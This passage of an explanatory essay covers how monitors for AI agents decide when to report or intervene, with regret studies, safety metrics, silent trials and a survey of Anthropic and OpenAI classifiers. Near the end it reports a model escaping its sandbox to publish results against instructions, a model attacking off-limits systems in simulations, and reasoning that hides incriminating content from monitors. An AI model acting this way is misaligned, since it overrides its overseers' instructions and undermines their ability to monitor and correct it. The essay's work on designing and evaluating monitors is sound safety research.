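$$\hat R(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\max_a u_a(h_i) - u_{\pi(h_i)}(h_i)\Bigr].$$

Cancelling order A, for example, has an expected regret of 0.95. The winner's curse inflates every regret in the study, because the best result is partly due to luck. It inflates them equally for controllers tested on the same branches, so the differences between their regrets are still meaningful.

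### How much the risk score misses

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment 26 times with different tasks, random seeds and agents. The table gives the average regrets.

| What the controller uses | Regret |
|---|---|
| Failure score, with two thresholds | 0.506 |
| Failure score, with a more flexible rule | 0.449 |
| Failure score, with thresholds chosen using the test results | 0.275 |
| One score trained on the results of intervening | 0.229 |
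| A few predicted quantities combined | 0.161 |
| All the features of the run | 0.110 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is 0.396 (95% confidence interval 0.310 to 0.488), about a fifth of the difference between a success and a failure. The failure score in the third row has an unfair advantage, since no real shop can choose its thresholds after seeing how the orders turn out, but it still does worse than a score trained on interventions.

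The failure score predicted failure fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies) of 0.06. But it didn't separate points that called for different actions. Among points with a score above 0.7, the best action was to hand over at 46% and to quit at 48%, and the two kinds were mixed along the whole range.

The researchers also tested recalibration. The agent's stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.463. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, reduced the error to 0.006. After they chose new thresholds, the regret was still 0.318.

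### What to train the monitor on

The controllers in the table differ in their inputs and decision rules as well as in what they predict. To isolate the effect of the prediction, Zhang and colleagues kept the same 26 features, learning method and two-threshold rule, and changed only what the model learned to predict. They repeated this on another set of runs, with six decision points spread over each run.

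| Quantity the model learned to predict | Regret, main set | Regret, points spread over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the handover succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of the handover | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Value of the handover | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Values of both, with a rule that compares them | 0.069 | 0.095 |

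Having the monitor estimate the value of the handover instead of failure cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. This is the strongest result in the study because the two rows differ only in what the monitor estimates.

The advantage, meaning the gain in expected value from intervening, was not the best target to estimate. It is enough for choosing between two actions, but these controllers could also quit. An intervention that raises the expected value from 0.7 to 0.8 has the same advantage as one that raises it from −0.8 to −0.7, but in the second case the controller should quit. A monitor with more than two options therefore needs to estimate the value of each one.

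The value of the handover alone did well partly because the expert, a planner, was so good. If it couldn't rescue a run, the small agent probably couldn't finish it either, so a low value also suggested that quitting was best. When the expert had to stop after two or three steps, every score trained only on the handover did worse on average than the failure score. Only the pair of values still did better than the failure score, with a regret of 0.106 against 0.232 when the expert had two steps.

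At the points covered by the right-hand column, handing over was best 78% of the time, so a controller that always handed over had a regret of 0.263. That is slightly better than the failure-triggered rule as the researchers would have deployed it (0.286). The controller that used all the features reached 0.088.

### Handing over to a real model

A built-in expert is rarely available outside a game, so Zhang and colleagues trained new controllers with GPT-5.4 as the model that takes over. They then froze the controllers and let them make live decisions on 300 unseen tasks.

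| Rule | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Handed over | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works alone | 24% | 76% | 0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | −0.391 |
| Hand over or quit by failure score | 37% | 36% | 27% | 48% | −0.146 |
| Choose by features of the run | 45% | 27% | 28% | 35% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.010 |

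The feature-based controller handed over less often than the failure-triggered one and succeeded more often. It also succeeded more often than a controller that always handed over, perhaps because the small agent could finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed. However, a difference of 15 tasks may be partly luck.

The result is less impressive in absolute terms, because the best controller was 0.03 better than giving up immediately. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence interval for that comparison. They also can't say how much of the improvement over the failure score came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better moments.

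### Where the gain is small

Estimating advantages can help much only if some intervention is better than continuing in at least some states, and if states that need different actions have the same risk score. Both conditions held in ALFWorld. The gain was smaller in three other tests.

| Test | Intervention | Regret with failure score | Regret with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, school experiments | Three correct steps, then back to the agent | 0.245 | 0.169 |
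| GSM8K, maths problems | The same model works out its answer again | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotpotQA, multi-article questions | The same model works out its answer again | 0.436 | 0.417 |

The HotpotQA difference could be due to chance. To test whether the intervention was too weak, the researchers replaced the second answer with one that was always correct. With the type of controller held fixed, the gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. This suggests that a weak intervention limited the gain on GSM8K, whereas on HotpotQA the failure score was already enough to make most of the right decisions. The test is only suggestive, because when an intervention always succeeds, the probability of failure is all the controller needs to decide whether to act, so the remaining gain must come from estimating that probability better.

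In a small ALFWorld pilot, there was at most one decision point out of eight where making the agent rethink its own plan worked better than letting it continue. Every controller learned to quit instead of making the agent rethink.

### How many trial branches?

Running both branches took about twice as long as running only the continuation. Replaying to points late in a run added more time. Each of the eight repetitions with spread-out decision points took between 4 and 17 hours.

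A developer may not need to run every branch, though. In a further experiment, the controller could also ask the agent to make a new plan. Trying both kinds of help at all 240 training points required 480 extra branches and gave a regret of 0.101, compared with 0.337 for the failure-triggered rule, which couldn't ask for a new plan. The researchers also ran only a quarter of the branches, choosing the 120 for which the current model's predictions were least certain. This gave a regret of 0.121, keeping 92% of the reduction in regret, while choosing 120 at random kept 79%.

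The shop would have to collect some of this data again whenever it changed the intervention, because the advantage of a handover depends on who is available to help, even though the risk of letting the agent continue doesn't. A controller trained with an inexperienced clerk would underestimate the advantage of handing over to a better clerk.

### A hard task, a weak model or an unlucky run

To predict which action will help, a monitor must also identify why a run is likely to fail. The two studies from late 2026 that distinguished hard tasks from bad runs provide further evidence that current monitors mostly identify the task or the model.

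In the October study, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues divided the pairs of failed and successful runs behind an AUROC into those from the same task and model and all the others. If $w$ is the share of same-task pairs, then

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1 - w)\,A_{\text{different}}.$$

In their data, $w$ was less than 0.0007. A monitor that perfectly ranked attempts at the same task, but whose scores were not comparable between tasks, would have an AUROC of only about 0.5003. The usual measure therefore reflects almost none of the skill a monitor needs to pick out a bad run.

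They also tested EarlyEval, a monitor released by another group, on 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. Before the agent had done anything, EarlyEval's AUROC was already as high as 0.72. Its predictions could depend only on the task at that point, so its AUROC among runs of the same task was exactly 0.5, which is chance. After five steps, its AUROC among runs of the same task was still between 0.45 and 0.52.

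Knowing which tasks are hard is useful for a different decision, choosing which tasks to attempt. With a limit of two million tokens, a system that chose tasks by their expected chance of success and token use solved 162 on average, compared with 53 for one that took the tasks in turn. However, the first system had access to the average token use of each task.

The November study, by Shi and Assunção, used 3,492 runs in which seven recent models each attempted up to 500 programming issues once. They measured each issue's difficulty by the share of 16 other models that failed it. Among runs still going after 20 steps, this share alone had an AUROC of 0.92. Monitors that read the run, but not the issue's text or the model's name, reached about 0.62.

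Even that modest figure partly reflected which model was running. When two models attempted the same issue and only one failed, a score based only on each model's overall ability picked the failed run 72% of the time, compared with about 60% for the monitors. When the stronger model had failed and the weaker one had succeeded, the monitors picked the failed run only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, apparently because they had learned to recognise the weaker models' runs.

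The cause matters because it determines which intervention has a positive advantage:

- On an issue that no available model can solve, the monitor should stop the run or ask a person. In Shi and Assunção's data, 45% of all failures were on issues that none of the seven models solved.
- If the model is too weak, a stronger one may help.
- If a capable model has had an unlucky run, a retry may be enough.

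Switching to a different model can seem to help even when retrying the same one would solve more issues. Suppose model A solves every issue with a probability of 0.7 and model B with 0.6. Trying both solves $1 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 88\%$ of issues, more than either solves alone, but trying A twice solves 91%. In a set of repeated runs by two older models, choosing the model with the better record on each issue raised success on new runs by only 0.09 percentage points.

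The difficulty scores rely on past results, which a developer may not have for a new task. Shi and Assunção tested fairly simple monitors on one benchmark, so a better monitor might still be able to use information from the run.

The same confusion may affect the controllers built by Zhang and colleagues, whose features include the type of household task. Zhang and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the training data, but a controller could still learn that the agent tends to fail at heating things and the expert doesn't. That is useful for deciding on a handover, since the expert has an advantage on such a task even when the run is going normally, but it would be misleading for deciding whether the same agent should retry.

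### Counting the harm of a violation

These experiments also counted failed tasks, not rule violations. For a safety rule, the value of each action must include the harm of a violation, which can completely change how the actions rank. In the test with GPT-5.4, the penalty for a failure equaled the reward for a success. If the penalty had been 1.2 times as large, quitting immediately would have been better than using the best controller. A controller trained with the larger penalty would presumably quit more often, so the developer's choice of penalties is part of the monitor's design.

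Estimating a reminder's effect also takes many more branches when violations are rare. Suppose one violation does enough harm to cancel out the value of 100 completed orders, and a reminder halves its probability from 2% to 1%. Each reminder is then worth one completed order, which is a large benefit. A single run with the reminder and a single run without it would usually both show no violation. The shop would need about 1,200 runs of each kind to measure the benefit with a standard error of half an order.

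Replaying is also harder for the shop than for a game. The shop would need copies of the payment provider, the warehouse and the customer. If the agent ships an unpaid kettle in a replay, the order must not reach the real warehouse, and a real customer can't go back to step 2 and react to a different message.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes estimating the effects from randomised interventions instead. The shop could decide by coin toss whether to add a reminder at a given step, then compare how the orders turned out. It would also have to specify whether later reminders are possible, because a reminder on Monday adds less if another is likely on Tuesday. The paper therefore distinguishes the effect of one intervention when later ones remain random, its effect when no others follow, and the effect of a whole policy compared with never intervening. The shop could randomise reminders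 while a separate check still blocked unpaid shipments, but it shouldn't switch off that check at random.

Another option is to label recorded runs in hindsight. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a monitor for coding agents on labels that reflect whether there was a concrete reason to expect an intervention to help and whether the agent could already recover by itself. This keeps the monitor from correcting every small mistake, but the accuracy of the labels depends on how well the annotator judges what would have happened otherwise.

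### A rise in predicted safety or a positive advantage?

The inequality that Alamdari and colleagues use to define an intervening monitor requires only that a change doesn't lower the predicted safety. To compare this with the advantage, let $R$ and $R'$ be the risk of a violation without and with the change, $T$ and $T'$ the value of the order apart from the rule, $w$ the harm of a violation, and $b$ the cost of making the change. The advantage is then

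$$\tau = w\,(R - R') - (T - T') - b.$$

The inequality uses only the sign of $R - R'$. If the change costs nothing and leaves the rest of the order unaffected, and if the horizon covers every violation that could still happen, then $\tau = w(R - R')$, so the advantage is positive exactly when predicted safety rises. A change with no effect still satisfies the inequality, although its advantage is zero.

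Otherwise, the inequality and the advantage can disagree about whether to act. Suppose a hold on the kettle order lowers the risk of a violation from 0.3 to 0.1, but costs 0.5 in lost sales and 0.05 for the clerk, measured against a completed order's value of 1. The hold satisfies the inequality, but its advantage is positive only if a violation is more than 2.75 times as bad as a completed order is good. That may be true for an unpaid kettle, but it probably isn't for a breach of a rule about greeting customers politely.

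The advantage and the inequality can also disagree the other way. If an order is worth 1, a friendlier message might add 0.2 to the expected value but raise the risk of a violation from 0.001 to 0.002. Its advantage is positive if a violation is less than 200 times as bad as an order is good, but it fails the inequality because it raises the risk. If the law requires the rule, the shop may not be free to accept more risk in exchange for more orders. It could then use the inequality to exclude changes that raise the risk, and choose the action with the highest value from those that remain.

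## When should a monitor only report, and when should it act?

The developer of a new monitor has to decide what an alarm should trigger, but can't pick the most valuable action without estimates of what each action is worth, and has none. The table lists the shop's options, which range from writing a line in a log to replacing the agent's output.

| Response to an alarm | Delay to the order | Cost of a false alarm | Harm it can prevent | Who makes the decision |
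|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | None | Almost nothing | None in this order, perhaps some in later ones | Whoever reads the log |
| Alert a clerk | None | A minute of the clerk's time | Slow harm, or harm the clerk can undo | The clerk |
| Ask a clerk and wait | Until the clerk replies | The clerk's minute and the customer's wait | Any harm that waiting doesn't cause | The clerk |
| Block the command | A retry, or the rest of the task | A paid kettle that doesn't ship | Harm from that command | Whoever set the threshold |
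| Modify the input or output | About one model call | A confused agent or a worse message | Harm the agent avoids after the change | Whoever designed the change |
| Replace the output | About one model call | A wrong action in the shop's name | Harm that a safe substitute avoids | Whoever chose the substitute |

Responses further down the table don't always do more harm when the alarm is false. A reminder in the prompt changes the agent's input but usually does less harm than a hold. Even a cautious response like asking a clerk can do harm, because an order flagged on Friday evening may wait until Monday, and by then the shop has broken its two-day promise.

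The shop also has to consider how hard it would be to undo the harm and the response. If a courier can usually recover a kettle that wasn't paid for, an alert may be enough. If the monitor cancels an order, the customer may buy elsewhere and never come back, so cancelling requires better evidence than sending a reminder.

When a monitor acts instead of only reporting, responsibility for letting a bad order through also shifts from a clerk who would have looked at it to the person who set the blocking threshold months earlier without seeing it. If the monitor replaces a message with "Your refund is on its way", the customer will expect the shop to pay, although neither the agent nor a clerk wrote it.

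### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for comparing such designs. They score what happens after each decision in two ways, for safety ($R^S$) and for how much of its job the system gets done ($R^M$). The measures are averages over the situations the system will meet:

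$$\text{Safety gain} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{\text{with monitor}} - R^S_{\text{without}}\bigr]$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{\text{perfect}} - R^S_{\text{with monitor}}\bigr]$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^M_{\text{without}} - R^M_{\text{with monitor}}\bigr]$$

"Perfect" refers to the same system with a monitored component that makes no mistakes, such as an agent that never ships a kettle that hasn't been paid for. Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the hazard without the monitor.

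The agent would ship 50 of the shop's 1,000 test orders without payment. An order scores 1 for safety if no unpaid kettle leaves the shop, and 1 for availability if a paying customer's kettle arrives on time. For simplicity, we assume the 50 customers never pay, clerks always judge correctly, and half of the good orders on hold arrive late.

| What the monitor does | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
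|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts clerks, who reach half of the flagged bad orders in time | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Holds orders with a score of at least 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Holds orders with a score of at least 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.002 | 0.095 |
| Replaces every output with "Please wait" | 0.050 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Blocks only shipping commands without a confirmation | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |

The last design is the best, but it needs reliable payment records and sole control of the shipping command. If the shop has only the risk score, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 prevents eight more unpaid shipments but delays 76 more kettles. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if an unpaid shipment is at least 9.5 times as bad as a late kettle. Someone has to specify how bad each outcome is, as with the robots' break-even false-alarm rate.

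The results depend heavily on how a developer scores safety and availability. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in a driving simulator where a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car. They degraded most of the camera images with smoke, glare or noise. The monitor stopped the car when an image looked faulty or when detected objects appeared in implausible ways. The researchers first counted how often the monitor caught the pedestrian detector's errors, then recorded what happened to the car.

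| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first count, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and rarely interfered without reason, but by the second it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. A single alarm in any of the 220 frames stopped the car for the rest of the run, so even a low rate of false alarms per frame could eliminate most of the driving time. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, which would reduce the loss. The accident figures are also rough because 15% of 53 runs is only eight accidents.

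A false alarm can make a system less safe, too. In another test, a drone that had lost its bearings had to pick a landing site from a photograph, and the monitor could reject sites. If the monitor rejected all of them, the drone cut its motors and came down by parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored it on recognising bad sites, but about a third when they scored the place where the drone would land, because rejecting a good site sometimes left only worse ones.

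### What acting does to the evidence

The shop could calculate its table because the monitor had run silently. Once the monitor holds orders, nobody can observe how those orders would have turned out. In a similar month, the log would show 78 holds and 10 unpaid shipments, and the agent's own violation rate could be anywhere from 1% to 8.8%, depending on how many of the held orders would have been violations. A manager who sees violations fall from 5% to 1% might conclude that the agent has improved and switch the monitor off.

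Retraining the monitor on this log could make it worse. The 40 bad orders it caught appear in the log as orders without a violation. If the developer labels them as good, the new version will learn that the clearest warning signs are harmless, and its only bad examples will be the 10 orders that the old version missed.

The later a monitor acts, the more evidence it leaves. If it blocks a shop's agent from shipping an order, the log still contains the shipping command, so the shop knows what the agent tried to do. If it instead adds a reminder one step earlier and the agent waits, the shop can't tell whether the agent would have waited anyway. But even after a block, the rest of the order shows only how the agent behaves after a refusal.

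Substituting another model's output can blur an evaluation's results in the same way. Inspect, a testing tool maintained by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has an option that lets Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answer when a safety classifier stops Claude Fable 5. With that option on, the score measures the two models together. This is useful to a customer who will use them that way, but not to someone who wants to know what Fable 5 can do alone.

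A monitor may raise fewer alarms because the system behaves better or because the monitor has less evidence to work with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which could explain some of the drop. Monitors can also become less reliable when developers train a system against their output, and OpenAI expects this to happen to the monitoring of written reasoning if the training pressure is strong enough.

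### Silent trials and untouched samples

In a silent trial, the monitor scores every order and records what it would have done, but changes nothing. The shop can then see what happened after every alarm, but the trial prevents no violations. The trial also has to be long if violations are rare. At one violation per 10,000 orders, the shop would need about 500,000 orders to see 50 violations.

A second safeguard can make the trial acceptable. If a simple check still blocks every shipping command that lacks a payment confirmation, no unpaid kettle leaves the warehouse, and each blocked command shows whether the earlier prediction was right.

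OpenAI used a related method to test whether its models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard security task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the test ran in a simulation with the safeguards in "observation-only mode". GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the off-limits systems in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Active safeguards might have stopped some of those attempts and hidden the difference between the models. The test was meant to measure the models' behaviour, though, not the safeguards' error rates.

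Replaying old logs is safer still, since it doesn't affect customers. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It warned that traffic changes over time and that old conversations are hard to reconstruct faithfully. A shop could test a monitor similarly, but replaying one reply doesn't show what the customer would have done next.

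The results of a silent trial also go out of date when the agent or the customers change. To keep collecting evidence, the shop can ignore a random share of the alarms. If it ignores 10% of 78 monthly alarms, about eight orders a month go through without intervention, and about four unpaid kettles ship. After a year, the shop can estimate the share of correct alarms to within about 10 percentage points. Ignoring half of the alarms would give the same precision in less than three months, but about 20 unpaid kettles would ship each month.

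The shop has to choose at random which alarms to ignore. If clerks choose, they will tend to pick orders that look harmless, and the monitor will seem worse than it is. The stakes also have to be low, so the shop might include only cheap kettles and always hold orders for expensive coffee machines. The sample then gives little information about coffee machines, which may attract a different kind of customer. For coffee machines, the shop has to rely on silent trials behind a second safeguard or on simulated orders.

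### What Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give forbidden help. Since then, both companies have deployed monitors that do more than refuse. The table covers five systems, as the companies describe them. It omits a sixth, Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks individual commands.

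| System | What triggers it | What it changes | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | A request or answer that a written list of rules forbids | Claude refuses | The user sees a refusal |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Signs of high-risk security work | A less capable model, GPT-5.2, answers | A notice, but at first only in a test version of one program |
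| Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Offensive security work and much of biology | A Claude Opus model answers, or the request fails | A notice, or a refusal that names the policy area |
| OpenAI's monitor for an internal long-running model (July 2026) | Signs that a series of actions is bypassing a user's limits or a safety boundary | The session pauses | An alert, after which the user can continue |
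| OpenAI's misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Signs that the agent is acting outside the user's instructions | The conversation pauses or ends | Often a request to review the action, but programs that use the API just stop |

Constitutional Classifiers have the most informative published figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* explains that Anthropic estimated the added computation by counting the text the classifiers would process in 1,000 real exchanges. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for language models, collects the results. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. A later version added only about 1% to computation and refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. The two refusal figures aren't quite comparable, because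 the first covers all additional refusals and the second covers only refusals of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains how such savings are possible. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks every exchange. A separate classifier examines the exchange only if the probe's score exceeds a threshold, and the system then averages the two scores. On Anthropic's test data, this was more robust than the separate classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. But when the probe misses a violation, the separate classifier never examines the exchange, so it can't correct the mistake.

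The monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, also has two stages. A fast classifier finds conversations about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides how risky they are. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. It caught 77.8% of risky prompts and 88.8% of risky responses, but only 37.1% of its alarms on prompts and 24.1% of its alarms on responses were correct. The share of correct alarms could be higher or lower on ordinary traffic, where harmless requests are easier to recognise but risky ones are much rarer.

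OpenAI chose to catch as much as possible and accept many false alarms. Rerouting makes those false alarms more tolerable because a wrongly flagged programmer still gets an answer, though a weaker one. But the programmer should know which model wrote it. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, notices would reach all programs within days of launch, and API logs named the model that answered. The guide describes the amount of rerouting only as "a very small portion of traffic".

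Anthropic seems to have learned a similar lesson about notices with Fable 5. Tech Jack Solutions, citing press reports, writes that the original design silently reduced the model's capability, and that Anthropic called this the "wrong tradeoff" and switched to visible rerouting. Anthropic now notifies users when it reroutes a blocked request. These requests go to Opus 4.8, though Anthropic later began using Opus 5 for biology. Developers who use the API can set up the retry on another model themselves, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains.

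Users can't tell from a notice whether the alarm was justified, and they may not have caused the alarm themselves. The classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 also check files, search results and stored memories, so Anthropic warns that text a user never typed can trigger them.

Tech Jack Solutions also reports Anthropic's figure that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involve a fallback. This isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% figure, which is a share of queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of an alarm, 4.9% of sessions with 100 queries would contain at least one. The Fable 5 figure also includes justified alarms, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

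A monitor's intervention can affect more than one request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an organisation whose traffic exceeds certain thresholds may lose access to OpenAI's security models for seven days, though it can appeal if it can't wait that long. If the organisation hasn't given its users separate identifiers, one user's requests can cut off all the others.

The two OpenAI monitors that pause sessions check whole series of actions, because steps that are each acceptable can lead to an unacceptable outcome. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added the first one after its long-running model misbehaved in internal use. When OpenAI replayed a small set of those situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. One of those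 was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out before running. The timeout was luck, so the harm that a missed action causes may understate how severe the action was.

Astra's monitor makes this approach available to customers. It runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. When the system can't link API requests into one conversation, it can only send an alert.

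OpenAI describes the first version of the internal monitor as "deliberately conservative" and says that Astra's safeguards may occasionally interrupt legitimate work. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the July post gives a false-alarm rate or a miss rate for these monitors, or mentions taking no action on a random share of alarms. Users who resume a paused session could provide some evidence about false alarms, but a user may click "continue" out of impatience even when the alarm was correct.

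### When a report comes too late

The case for acting is simplest when nobody can undo the harm. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The experiment's public instructions were to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead, finding a way out of its sandbox to do it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and several later records built on the method, so no report could have made the results private again.

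However, the model took an hour to find the way out, so an alert at the start of that hour might have been enough. The monitor has to act by itself only if the harm would come before a person could respond. Even then, it can often make the agent wait for the person. This works for a shipping command, which can wait overnight with little harm, but not for a car heading for an obstacle.

The risk of a very large harm can justify acting on weak evidence. Because misuse of Fable 5 could be catastrophic, Anthropic accepts that its biology classifiers also stop legitimate work. But the classifiers also do harm. Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research and drug development, and if this delays a treatment, the harm to some patients can't be undone. Rerouting requests to a weaker model reduces this harm, and giving verified researchers access can reduce it further.

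### Weak alarms, rare violations and disputed rules

A monitor with many false alarms does less damage if it only reports. Suppose only 10 of 100,000 orders would break the payment rule, and the monitor still catches 80% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 4%. It then catches eight violations and raises about 4,000 false alarms. If it holds every flagged order, and half of the flagged orders that break no rule arrive late, the shop delays about 250 good orders for each violation it prevents.

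False alarms still take time to review when a monitor only reports. At a minute per alarm, a clerk would spend 67 hours finding eight bad orders, and might stop reading carefully long before the end. OpenAI lists low precision among the remaining risks of its cybersecurity monitor because the extra reviews can delay the detection of real attackers. If a violation is more than 250 times as bad as a late kettle delivery, holding the orders may still be right. The shop can also choose a less disruptive response, such as a reminder, if earlier tests show that it works. To choose, the shop needs to know how much each intervention would help, as well as the risk of a violation.

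Reporting is also the better choice when people disagree about what a rule covers. Suppose the shop forbids its agent from pressuring customers, and the staff disagree about whether "only two kettles left" counts. If the monitor blocks the sentence, it enforces one interpretation in every conversation, and nobody discusses the cases. If it logs the sentence instead, the staff can read some examples and settle the question. OpenAI notes that experts may disagree about borderline cases even when they use the same definitions.

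But while the staff argue, the agent keeps sending the sentence, so in practice the shop follows the interpretation that allows it. The shop could block the cases that everyone considers pressure, such as a false claim about stock, and log the rest.

One monitor can therefore respond in several ways. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to deny unauthorised ones, pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person's approval, and "fail closed", meaning refuse, when no review is available. The shop could block every shipping command that lacks a confirmation, ask a clerk about paid orders still in the warehouse on Wednesday, and log messages that may have misled someone. Failing closed suits the payment rule but not the two-day promise, so if no clerk answers by Wednesday evening, the monitor should ship the paid order itself.
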